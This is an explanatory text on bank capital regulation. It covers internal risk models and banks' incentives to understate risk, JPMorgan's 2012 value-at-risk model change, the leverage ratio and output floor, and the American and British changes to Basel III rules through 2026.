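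Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, conclude that banks have less discretion when their supervisor is more distant from them, and that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. Together with the larger falls in risk weights under weak supervision, this suggests that supervisors were lenient towards domestic banks. It is harder to tell whether they favoured those banks or lacked the staff and data to challenge them. German supervisors, for example, did not see the interest rates on loans, so they could not run the test that gave the strongest reason to doubt the banks' estimates. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors deliberately granted banks some relief, because officials later described the low estimates as a problem to fix.

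### Penalties for abnormal losses

Colliard's analysis also offers a remedy, which is to penalize banks for abnormally high losses. Supervisors can see those losses even when they cannot tell whether a bank is using its model honestly, so the penalties can restore truthful reporting.

If a bank has 1,000 borrowers whose true default probability is 1% but reports 0.5%, its report implies about 5 defaults a year, and it will have about 10. Suppose the supervisor fines any bank that reports 0.5% and has more than 10 defaults in a year, and any bank that reports 1% and has more than 17. If borrowers default independently of one another, a bank that truthfully reports either rate would pay the fine in about 1.4% of years, while a bank that reports 0.5% when the truth is 1% would pay in about 42%. A fine of more than about 2.5 times the yearly saving from the lower estimate would make honest reporting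 cheaper. Using Kashyap, Stein and Hanson's figure for the cost of capital, that is only about 0.11 per 100 lent.

In practice, borrowers often default together. In the formula's terrible year, 98 of 1,000 borrowers honestly rated at a 0.5% default probability would default, and the supervisor would fine honest banks when they could least afford it. Comparing each bank's losses with other banks' losses in the same year would help, unless all the banks had been too optimistic. A bank that has already failed cannot pay a fine. For the safest borrowers, where the German errors were largest, defaults may be too rare for the penalty to have much effect within a few years.

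Regulators already apply this kind of penalty to models of trading risk, which they can check against daily gains and losses. *Banks Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) examines whether the existing rules get banks to reveal their true risk.

A supervisor can also audit banks' models, but audits are expensive. In Colliard's model, the supervisor therefore makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk than would be ideal. If halving a default probability saved 0.5 of capital instead of 1.82, a bank would have less reason to understate the probability, and the supervisor could audit less. But the rules would then treat safe and risky loans more alike, which was the weakness of the 1988 accord.

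## How JPMorgan changed a trading-risk model in 2012

Banks also use their own models to set capital for trading in shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price or event). A low estimate of risk should be easier to catch in these models than in credit models, because a bank learns its trading profit or loss every day. Even so, in January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, adopted a model that roughly halved the reported risk of a unit that later lost about $6 billion.

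### Value at risk and the 1996 amendment

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a small share of days. One way to estimate it is to calculate what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days. Suppose the six worst results are losses of $48 million, $31 million, $22 million, $17 million, $14 million and $12 million. Losses exceeded $12 million on five days, or 1% of the 500, so the one-day value at risk is $12 million at the 99% level. It would still be $12 million if the worst loss had been $480 million.

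The choice of past days matters a great deal, since a bank that looks back only over calm years will get a low figure.

*Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) traces the value-at-risk method to work at Bankers Trust in the late 1970s. It spread widely after 1994, when J.P. Morgan, one of JPMorgan Chase's predecessors, published its own version, RiskMetrics. In 1996 the Basel Committee extended the 1988 accord to cover trading losses and let banks choose between a standard method and their own models. To use its own model, a bank needed its supervisor's approval and had to meet conditions on management oversight, stress tests and outside validation. Banks had a reason to invest in their own models because these usually produced lower capital requirements than the standard method.

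The Committee set the confidence level at 99% and the period at ten days. In most cases the rule was:

capital = (3 + penalty) × average ten-day value at risk

Banks often estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. In the example, that gives about $38 million, so the bank would need $114 million of capital if it had no penalty.

### The back-test

The penalty depends on a back-test, which counts the days in the past year when the bank lost more than its model's one-day estimate. An accurate model should produce two or three such days in 250. Sizova sets out the original penalty scale.

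| Days with a loss above the estimate | Penalty | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 0.40 | May withdraw approval of the model |
| 6 | 0.50 | May withdraw approval |
| 7 | 0.65 | May withdraw approval |
| 8 | 0.75 | May withdraw approval |
| 9 | 0.85 | May withdraw approval |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | Withdraws approval |

The first four days carry no penalty because losses can exceed even an accurate model's estimate by chance. If losses on different days are independent, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of reaching five such days in a year.

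The financial penalty for understating risk is weak. Suppose the bank in the example halves its estimate, from $38 million to $19 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will lose more than the estimate about 31 times a year and receive the maximum penalty. But its capital requirement will be 4 × $19 million, or $76 million, a third less than the $114 million required if it had reported honestly. Any understatement of more than a quarter saves capital even after the maximum penalty. Deterrence therefore depends on banks fearing that the supervisor will withdraw approval for their models.

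The test also compared a bank's total trading results with its total estimate, so a bad model of one portfolio could go unnoticed if the rest of the bank's trading was going well.

### The London portfolio

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that rise or fall in value with the chance that companies will default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against losses in its other businesses during a recession.

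Two long reports describe what happened next. A task force of JPMorgan's managers published the first in January 2013. A committee of the bank's board agreed with that report's substance, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which also warned that regulators might see the facts differently. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the second in March 2013. It runs to about 300 pages, plus 600 pages of exhibits.

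In late 2011 the bank told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, because new rules called Basel 2.5 were about to raise capital requirements for trading. Selling enough of the portfolio would have cost roughly $500 million. The traders instead bought new positions meant to offset the old ones and earn income. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* says the bank blamed the loss on a misguided attempt to cut risk-weighted assets while staying profitable.

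As the portfolio grew, so did its value at risk. For its internal limits, JPMorgan used a one-day figure at the 95% level, which losses should exceed about one day in twenty. Events then moved quickly:

- **Mid-January 2012:** The unit's figure passed its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row.
- **23 January:** The bank temporarily raised the bankwide limit to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon.
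- **27 January:** The new model put the unit's value at risk at $66 million. The old one gave $132 million.
- **13 April:** The bank told investors that the unit's average for the first quarter was $67 million.
- **10 May:** The bank announced a loss of about $2 billion, went back to the old model and corrected the average to $129 million.

The model ran on a series of spreadsheets that a London analyst had to fill in by hand, "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another", in the task force's words, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that one formula contained an error that lowered the result. It divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105,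 gives 9.5%. Dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%, so the measured rates looked half as volatile as they were.

Value at risk was one of several warnings. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Staff often responded by disputing the measure or raising the limit. According to the task force, the unit's own risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the unit's judgment and execution in the first quarter poor.

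The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, received notice of the January breaches and of the new model's effect, but the Senate investigators found that it did not look into either at the time. They also accused the bank of withholding information about the portfolio from the OCC. Even so, the notices the OCC did receive were reason enough to ask questions.

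### What the evidence shows about motive

There is good evidence that JPMorgan wanted to reduce its risk-weighted assets and that its reviewers were under pressure to approve the model. The analyst who built the model reported to a trader, who told him in an email on 23 January to "keep the pressure" on the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

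The Senate investigators alleged that the unit rushed the model through to end the breach and reduce its capital requirement. The bank said its staff thought the old model overstated risk. Work on the replacement began in 2011, before the January breach, which supports the bank's account to some extent. But the timing of the approval supports the Senate's, and staff could sincerely have thought the old model too cautious while also wanting a lower risk figure. Neither report showed that anyone introduced the spreadsheet error on purpose. Staff would probably have found an error that raised the figure sooner, because people who want a low figure have little reason to check one when they get it.

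The losses reached about $6.2 billion by the end of 2012. In September 2013 JPMorgan paid $920 million in fines to American and British authorities, and the US derivatives regulator fined it another $100 million the following month. The bank admitted breaking securities laws, mainly through poor controls and inaccurate financial reports. The board had already cut Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million. American prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses by misstating the positions' value, but dropped the case in 2017. The charges did not concern the value-at-risk model.

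Although the faulty model did not create the losing positions, it removed a warning that would otherwise have continued. The corrected average for the whole quarter was $129 million, well above the unit's limit of $95 million.

### How common this is

The Basel Committee tested banks' trading models by having the banks assess identical made-up portfolios. McNamara and colleagues describe the second exercise, in which 17 banks from nine countries assessed 42 portfolios. For one of the two most diversified portfolios, the capital requirements ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. An important cause was how many years of data each bank used. The range shows how much room banks have to choose a convenient model, but it doesn't show how many banks do so.

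In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng looked for signs that banks had a motive for understating their trading risk. They found that large banks' trading losses exceeded the banks' own estimates substantially more often in the quarter after a bank's equity capital had fallen. This matches the evidence on credit models in Germany and the United States. Sizova reports two of their other findings. Banks with larger trading businesses at the start of 2006 understated their risk more in the years to 2013. Understatement was also concentrated near the point where the penalties begin, as random modelling errors would not be, and banks already facing high penalties did not show the same pattern.

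Sizova's own sample is about twice as large, with 920 quarterly observations of 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. In the banks' reports, she found 252 changes to their models, of which 146 lowered the capital requirement and 96 raised it. JPMorgan made 28 changes, of which 23 lowered its requirement and four raised it. Among the 11 banks that published amounts, the average reduction was about $126 million and the average increase was $52 million.

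Some of those reductions may have been justified. Losses exceeded the banks' estimates an average of 0.38 times a quarter. Accurate models would have produced about 0.63, so the banks' models were slightly too cautious overall. But they were too cautious from 2002 to 2006, when the average was about 0.1, and not cautious enough from 2007 to 2010, when it was 1.1 and the banks most needed the capital.

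### Penalties and honest reporting

Sizova also worked out what penalties would make honest reporting a bank's best choice. In her model, a bank knows how likely its investment is to fail and reports a probability to the regulator. A lower report means a lower capital requirement, but if the investment fails, the bank pays a penalty based on what it reported. For a bank that is indifferent to risk, the condition for honesty is:

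capital saved by reporting slightly less risk = true probability of failure × extra penalty

The penalty must therefore be highest for banks that report the least risk. Her numerical example, scaled here to an investment of 100, shows how this condition works, although its capital requirements are far above real ones.

| Reported probability of failure | Required capital | Penalty if the investment fails |
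|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62 | 97 |
| 33% | 71 | 65 |

A bank with a true probability of 33% could save 9 in capital by reporting 25%. But its penalty would rise by 32, and with a 33% chance of paying that penalty, it would lose about 10.6 on average, more than it saved. A bank with a true probability of 25% has no reason to report 33% either, since it would need 9 more in capital to save an expected 8 in penalties. Smaller penalties can keep risk-averse banks honest, so the Basel scale might be enough if banks were cautious.

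Sizova's data suggest banks are not cautious enough. The average penalty was at least $11 million a quarter, a small fraction of what banks saved by loosening their models. Each extra day in the past year when losses exceeded the model's estimate made a bank about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt a stricter model, when it should have become more likely. This result is fragile because it relies partly on swings in share prices to separate cause from effect, and those swings could also affect when banks change their models. In a 2021 draft with data up to 2016, Sizova found a small effect in the opposite direction.

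Her result on American banks is also discouraging. After the Federal Reserve tightened its trading rules in 2013, those banks reported about 35% less risk than the foreign banks, and their losses exceeded their estimates about 50% more often. But the sample included only six American banks, and other things also changed for them in those years.

Basel III halves the penalties, to between 0.20 and 0.50, but it also cuts the basic multiplier from 3 to 1.5. The maximum penalty therefore still adds a third to the requirement and is as weak a deterrent as before. Sizova overstates the change in warning that the smaller penalties weaken the incentive further.

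That leaves much of the work to supervisors. Sizova found that losses exceeded new models' estimates less often in countries with more supervisors per bank, and that better-trained supervisors seemed to help when a bank had already incurred a penalty. After the financial crisis, the OCC increased its staff of quantitative economists from 31 to 53 and began building its own models to check the banks' results. According to McNamara and colleagues, an anonymous Treasury official called this a waste of time, partly because the government's modellers had less experience than the banks'.

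## The leverage ratio and the output floor as limits on internal models

Audits and penalties still start from a bank's own estimate of its risk. Basel III added two limits that apply even when nobody notices that the estimate is wrong. The leverage ratio, from 2010, limits a bank's total exposures relative to its capital, regardless of risk weights. The output floor, from 2017, stops a bank's internal models from lowering its risk-weighted assets below a set percentage of the figure from the regulator's standard method. That percentage will be 72.5% once countries have fully phased in the floor.

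### The two rules and the abolished models

The first rule is:

leverage ratio = core capital ÷ total exposures ≥ 3%

The Basel leverage ratio counts a government bond of 100 and a loan of 100 to a struggling company as 100 each. Its measure of exposure also includes some items that are not on the balance sheet. The older American ratio counted only balance-sheet assets, which let Citigroup and others avoid it through their commercial paper vehicles.

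The largest banks already face an additional risk-based capital requirement because their failure would do so much damage, and the consultancy Finadium reports that the 2017 package adds half of that percentage to the leverage ratio they must meet. A bank that needs extra capital of 2% of its risk-weighted assets must therefore have a leverage ratio of 4%, which is the standard 3% plus an extra 1%. If it falls short of the extra 1%, it faces limits on dividends and other payouts, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized*.

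The output floor works on risk-weighted assets:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the models' figure and 72.5% of the standard figure

Banks must also publish the figure calculated under the standardised approach, so outsiders can see how much internal models lower a bank's capital requirement, even when the bank is well above the floor.

Banks' incentive to understate risk is one reason to limit their internal models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), where the Basel Committee is based, gave another, which is that some assets default too rarely for anyone to model them reliably.

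The Committee therefore banned internal models for a few risks. Banks must use a standard formula for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. They can also no longer use their own models for the credit risk of shareholdings, or for the risk that a derivatives contract loses value because the trading partner's credit weakens. For loans to other banks and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, they may still estimate the probability of default but no longer the share of the loan they would lose in a default.

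The Committee also set minimum values for many of the remaining estimates. For instance, a bank cannot enter a default probability below 0.05% for a company. This minimum would have corrected only a little of the error in German banks' estimates for their safest-looking loans.

### One bank under both rules

Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, with 400 in company loans, 400 in mortgages and 200 in government bonds. With standard risk weights of 100%, 50% and 0%, its risk-weighted assets are 600. Under Basel III it needs core capital of 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets, including a standard buffer. The output floor means it must count at least 72.5% of the 600, or 435, even if its internal models produce a lower figure. The binding rule is whichever requires the most capital.

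| Risk-weighted assets by the bank's models | Capital required by the models | Capital required by the output floor | Capital required by the leverage ratio | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 46.8 | 37.0 | 30.0 | Models |
| 450 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 | Models |
| 400 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 30.0 | Output floor |
| 300 | 25.5 | 37.0 | 30.0 | Output floor |

As the bank's models estimate lower risks, its required capital falls from 46.8 to 37.0 but no further. If the leverage ratio were the only limit, it could fall to 30.0.

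The leverage ratio never binds in this table, but it would for a bank with safer assets. If the bank replaces half of its company loans with government bonds, its standard risk-weighted assets drop to 400 and the output floor requires only 24.7. The leverage ratio still requires 30.0, which the bank's models cannot affect. On these numbers, the leverage ratio requires more capital than the output floor at any bank whose average standard risk weight is below about 49%.

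The leverage ratio and the output floor are both cruder than the internal models they limit. Once the output floor binds, every loan to an unrated company needs the same capital, about 6.2 per 100 lent, however safe the borrower is. This brings back a weaker form of the incentive that the 1988 accord gave banks to sell safe loans and keep risky ones.

The floor adds less capital in practice than the example might suggest. According to BIS monitoring data for December 2024, the full Basel III rules would raise the minimum core capital of large international banks by 1.4%. Risk-based requirements would add 2.7%, including 1.7 points from the floor, but the leverage ratio would then add less, which offsets 1.4 points of the rise. These are averages, and a bank with unusually low modelled risk weights would face a much larger increase.

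### Which ratio predicted bank failures

The best-known argument for simple rules is *The dog and the frisbee*, by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee with a rule of thumb, without solving the physics. They argued that regulators had instead answered each crisis with more detailed rules and more finely tuned risk weights. They tested simple and complex measures on past data. According to the Bank of England's summary, the leverage ratio and measures based on market prices predicted the crisis better than complex risk-weighted measures and models with many indicators.

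A complex measure can do worse than a simple one even if nobody manipulates it, because banks have too little data to estimate all its inputs accurately. A bank with 1,000 borrowers, each with a true default probability of 0.1% a year, should see about five defaults in five years. But if the borrowers default independently, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the bank will see two or fewer and estimate the probability at 0.04% or less. A large bank needs thousands of such estimates, and a few calm years will lower many of them at once. The leverage ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use estimates of risk.

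Mariathasan and Merrouche obtained a more qualified result in the 2012 version of their study, which covers the years 2007 to 2010.

| | Risk of a crisis is low | Risk of a crisis is high |
|---|---|---|
| Banks under Basel II | Risk-weighted ratio predicts failure better | Leverage ratio predicts failure better |
| Other banks | About equal | About equal |

In calm conditions, risk weights carried useful information, and finer measurement improved on a flat ratio. The improvement disappeared when a crisis was likely, which is when supervisors most need a reliable warning. Manipulation could explain this pattern, since banks that expect trouble have more reason to lower their risk weights. Models fitted to calm years could also explain it, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

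Bank size also seems to matter. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 American failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios helped to predict the failure of small ones. American banks were still using the 1988 risk weights in those years, so their own credit models cannot explain the result. The result fits poorly with the bottom row of the table, though few of the 417 banks were large.

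This evidence justifies having a leverage ratio, but it is weaker support for relying on one alone, because most countries outside North America had no binding leverage ratio before the crisis and their banks had no reason to game it. The ratio may predict failure less well once every bank manages its business around it.

In the United States, most community banks can ignore risk weights if they accept a single leverage requirement, set well above 3%. Changes in 2026 opened this option to 348 more banks and left only 60 community banks excluded, according to *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026).

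### The case against a flat limit

Large banks object that the leverage ratio gives them a reason to take more risk. The safer bank in the example needs capital of 30 under the leverage ratio, whatever it owns. It could swap government bonds worth about 87 for company loans, which pay more, before the output floor required more capital. The Clearing House, the large banks' trade group, wrote in American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* that the ratio's core problem is that it treats central bank deposits and Treasury securities (US government bonds) like loans to heavily indebted companies.

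The effect is real but seems small. *Basel III Leverage Ratio* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) estimates from data on European banks that a binding leverage ratio raises risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. A bank with an average risk weight of 40% would move to about 42%. The paper also finds that the extra capital more than offsets the added risk. With a 3% leverage ratio, a bank could increase its risk-weighted assets by 6 points and still be significantly less likely to get into distress.

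The argument about government bonds is stronger, because the profit on trading them is small. Suppose a bank earns 0.1 a year, after funding costs, from holding bonds worth 100 to sell to customers. With capital of 5 against them, it earns 2% on its capital, and with capital of 3 it earns 3.3%. Both returns are unattractive, but the bank has less reason to give up the business at 3.3%. If many banks gave it up, investors who needed to sell government bonds quickly might find few buyers. That happened to some extent in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to buy Treasuries on a huge scale.

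A limit on banks can also push lending to firms it doesn't cover, as Kashyap, Stein and Hanson warned. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in March 2026 that easier capital rules would reduce the incentive for mortgages and business loans to leave the regulated banking sector. Some respondents to a Bank of England review made the same complaint about Britain. The Bank agreed that British companies now borrow more from markets and other lenders, but it found no evidence that banks were restricting loans to protect their capital ratios. Other lenders can be better placed than banks to make some kinds of risky loan, as the Bank also said, and lending that moves for that reason is not an argument against the limit.

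### Shrinking for the reporting date

Banks game the leverage ratio too. The easiest way is through repo, short-term lending in which the borrower hands over bonds as security and buys them back, often the next day. Repo is very safe, so it adds little to risk-weighted assets, but it counts in full towards the leverage ratio. It is also easy to stop and restart, so banks that report only their position at the end of each quarter shrink their repo lending just before that date and rebuild it just afterwards, a practice known as window dressing.

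For example, a bank with capital of 30 has exposures of 1,100 on a normal day. On the last day of the quarter it lets 100 of repo loans lapse.

| | Exposures used in the ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1,100 | 2.73% |
| Last day of the quarter | 1,000 | 3.00% |
| Average of all 90 days | 1,099 | 2.73% |

If the regulator looks only at the last day of the quarter, the bank passes. With a daily average, cutting exposures for one day barely changes the ratio. To pass, the bank would have to actually reduce its leverage by keeping its exposures at 1,000 for the whole quarter.

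Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority planned average-based disclosure rules to stop window dressing, and GlobalCapital's *PRA targets ‘window dressing’ with average leverage ratio* described them as stricter than those in the rest of Europe. The basic American leverage ratio also uses average assets. If only some countries use averages, two banks with the same published ratio may have quite different leverage for most of the quarter, and banks under the looser rule have an advantage in repo lending.

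Window dressing also forces hedge funds and bond dealers that borrow through repo to find other lenders at the end of the quarter or pay more. But it is much easier to correct than an optimistic credit model, since the regulator only has to measure leverage on more days and does not need to judge anyone's estimate of risk.

### The American relaxation of 2025

The United States had held its eight largest banks to a stricter version of Basel's leverage ratio, called the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio. On 25 November 2025 three agencies relaxed it in a joint rule, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). Banks could adopt the new version from January 2026 and had to by April. The surcharge in the next table is the largest banks' additional risk-based requirement.

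| | Old requirement | New requirement | Fall in required core capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole banking group | 5% | 3% plus half of the group's surcharge | $13 billion, or 1.4% |
| Insured banks within the group | 6% | 3% plus half of the group's surcharge, up to 4% | $219 billion, or 28% |

The Federal Reserve's staff gave their reasons for the change in a memo, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025). They argued that a leverage requirement works best as a backstop to risk-based rules. In many cases it had become the binding rule, which discouraged banks from trading Treasuries and encouraged riskier business. The new formula also matches the one in the Basel standard. The staff acknowledged that banks could now increase their leverage, possibly by taking risks that the risk weights miss, such as holding bonds that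 have a weight of zero but are not entirely safe.

Most of the $219 billion cannot go straight to shareholders, because the group as a whole still has to meet its risk-based requirement. Suppose a group has exposures of $4,000 billion, a surcharge of 2% and a risk-based requirement of $195 billion. Its leverage requirement falls from $200 billion to $160 billion, but the capital it needs falls only to $195 billion.

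This protection lasts only while the risk-based requirement stays high, a central point in Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's dissent. In the example, if lower risk weights later cut the risk-based requirement to $175 billion, the group's capital could fall to that level, whereas the old leverage ratio would have kept it at $200 billion. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, put the fall in the groups' leverage requirement, taken alone, at $209 billion. He argued that the lower leverage requirement gives banks more reason to game their risk weights, which a leverage ratio is meant to prevent.

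Barr also doubted that the relief would help the Treasury market. Banking groups do most of their Treasury trading through their securities firms, but nearly all the relief goes to their insured banks. He expected the groups to use it for dividends and more profitable business, leaving none for a crisis. He would have accepted a much smaller change if the regulators had also put the rest of Basel III into effect.

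Another governor, Cook (2025), was sympathetic to the change for whole groups but could not support the 28% cut at insured banks. She argued that capital in a foreign subsidiary may be hard to bring back if losses hit the whole group at once. She also wanted an analysis of all the planned changes together, because a series of reasonable steps can add up to a large fall in capital. Her concern was well founded, since by February 2026 the Federal Reserve was considering changes to all four main parts of its capital rules for large banks, including stress tests and the surcharge on which the new leverage ratio depends.

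Miran (2025) writes in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* that he voted for the rule but wanted to exclude Treasuries and central bank reserves from the ratio entirely. The agencies refused, to keep the ratio treating all exposures alike. Excluding only reserves might do little harm, since they are about as safe as an asset can be. But Treasuries can lose value when interest rates rise, and exempting them would bring back a risk weight of zero.

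In October 2026 Bowman said banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That is some evidence against Barr's prediction, but it doesn't resolve his doubt about what banks will do in a crisis, when they may already have used up the room.

### Britain's response

In Britain the leverage ratio had become the binding rule for three of the seven major banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026). Average risk weights had fallen, so the risk-based requirement had fallen too. The Bank of England found some evidence that banks' assets had become safer, but it also saw growth in complex and opaque lending. It thought the leverage ratio might be especially useful for such lending, because risk weights are most likely to be wrong there.

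Part of the problem was an oversight. The Bank sets a buffer that it can reduce in a downturn. In 2019 it raised the buffer's normal level from 1% to 2% and lowered other risk-based requirements to compensate. The leverage requirement includes 35% of the same buffer, so it rose by 0.35 percentage points, but nobody made a matching reduction there.

In July 2026 the Bank proposed to remove that buffer from the leverage ratio and to lower the basic minimum from 3.25% to 3%, with a new buffer of 0.25% that it could cut in a crisis. Systemically important banks face an extra requirement, and its leverage version would rise from 35% to 50% of the risk-based one, in line with Basel. Overall, the leverage ratio required of large banks would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. Some members of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee feared "an unwanted increase in market-based leverage", according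 to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*, and the committee agreed to look at safeguards first.

The Bank of England finished its wider capital review in November. Its proposals would lower core capital requirements for major banks by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Days later, an industry panel doubted that leverage ratio relief would do much for trading in British government bonds. *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the panel thought the market needed other steps as government debt rises.

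## How far states have kept to the Basel III rules since 2017

Neither Britain nor the United States had put the last part of Basel III into effect when they eased their leverage rules. The Basel Committee completed that part on 7 December 2017. It contains the output floor and new standard methods for credit and operational risk. The Committee finished a companion set of trading-risk rules in 2019. Members were to start applying the rules in January 2022, and the output floor was to reach 72.5% in January 2027. When the pandemic began, the Committee delayed both dates by a year so that banks and supervisors could deal with the emergency.

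Most of the large members missed the second date as well.

| | Start of the main rules | Exceptions and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | Trading-risk rules later |
| Canada | 2023 | Output floor frozen at 67.5% in 2025 |
| Japan | March 2024 for international banks | Output floor phased in |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Output floor phased in |
| European Union | January 2025 | Trading-risk rules postponed twice, to January 2027 |
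| Britain | Set for January 2027 | Trading-risk models a year later |
| United States | No date in the 2026 proposal | |

The early delays were mostly due to the pandemic and the amount of work involved. From 2024, regulators in London, Brussels and Ottawa said they were delaying because they did not know what the United States would do.

### The American proposal of 2023

American regulators published their plan on 27 July 2023. It would give banks three years to adjust, starting in 2025. According to regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023), the Federal Reserve approved the plan by four votes to two and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) by three to two. The regulators expected it to raise required core capital at the affected banking groups by 16%.

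Banks responded with what Deccan Herald's *US to propose bank capital rule revisions as soon as this month* calls "an unprecedented lobbying campaign", and regulators faced a possible lawsuit. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, circulated a Reuters story in which the Bank of England estimated that the same international package would raise requirements at British banks by only 3%. The group said such gaps made borrowing more expensive for American companies and made it harder for them to compete abroad.

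Each of those percentages measures a change from a country's existing rules, so they don't show which country's banks need more capital. If banks in one country need capital of 10 and banks in another need 12, increases of 16% and 3% take them to 11.6 and about 12.4, so the banks with the larger increase still need less. Judging whether the 2023 plan put American banks at a disadvantage would require comparing the final requirements for similar banks, which is much harder.

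The campaign worked. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined major revisions that would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by an estimated 9%. *How regulators have overhauled contentious Basel Endgame capital hike rule* (Lang, 2024) says the revisions followed "intense industry pushback". After Donald Trump won the election in November, Barr and the heads of the other two agencies promised not to advance any major rules before the change of government. Barr still wanted the work finished "to raise capital standards to a level playing field across the international system", as quoted in PwC's *Basel III paused, digital payments rule* (2024).

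Michelle Bowman at the Federal Reserve and Travis Hill at the FDIC both voted against the 2023 proposal. By 2026 Bowman had succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, and Hill was chairman of the FDIC. Domestic politics can therefore explain most of the change in American policy, regardless of what other countries did.

### The replacement of March 2026

The three agencies started again on 19 March 2026 with a package that Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as a second full attempt at the 2017 standards. Federal Reserve staff set out its expected effects in a memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*. The next table compares the memo's figures for the largest international banks with the two earlier estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel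 III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The estimates cover slightly different groups of banks.

| Proposal | Change in required core capital | A bank that needed 100 would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +16% | 116 |
| 2024 revision | +9% | 109 |
| 2026, Basel III part only | +1.4% | 101.4 |
| 2026, with a lower surcharge | −2.4% | 97.6 |
| 2026, with stress-test changes too | −4.8% | 95.2 |

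The Basel III part alone still raises requirements a little. Banks would need more capital for trading and slightly less for ordinary lending. The overall reduction comes from two requirements that the United States adds to the basic ratio.

The first is the surcharge on the eight largest banks. American regulators calculate it in two ways, one taken from Basel and one of their own, and each bank must meet the higher result. The proposal would lower the result of the American calculation, partly to account for economic growth since regulators set its numbers. It would also make the surcharge harder to game. Banks would report several of the underlying figures as averages over the year, so shrinking for the last day of December would no longer help them much. The surcharge would also move in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. Crossing a threshold would then raise the capital requirement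 of a bank with $1,500 billion in risk-weighted assets by $1.5 billion instead of $7.5 billion, so the bank would have less reason to manage its business around the threshold.

The second is the stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set an extra capital requirement. Basel III adds capital requirements for trading and operational losses, which the stress test already covered. Aiken and colleagues argue that banks should not have to hold capital twice for the same risk. By their estimate, changes to those parts of the test lower requirements by 4.3%, while other changes raise them by 1.9%. They expect the combined requirement for trading and operational risk to stay about the same.

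Smaller banks would get larger reductions. Required core capital would fall by 7.8% at banks with assets under $100 billion. At the regional banks above that size, new risk weights would lower it by 6.1%, but these banks would also have to start counting unrealised gains and losses on some of their bonds, which would raise it by 3.1%. The existing rules let them ignore unrealised losses, and several failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose.

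Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". He said the United States could adopt Basel III and refine the surcharge without materially weakening its capital rules, as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The same article puts the total reduction for the largest banks, including the leverage-ratio change of 2025, at close to 6%, or $60 billion. In June, the banks asked for lower requirements on trading, a further cut in the surcharge and no capital charge for unused credit card limits, according to Miami Herald's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*.

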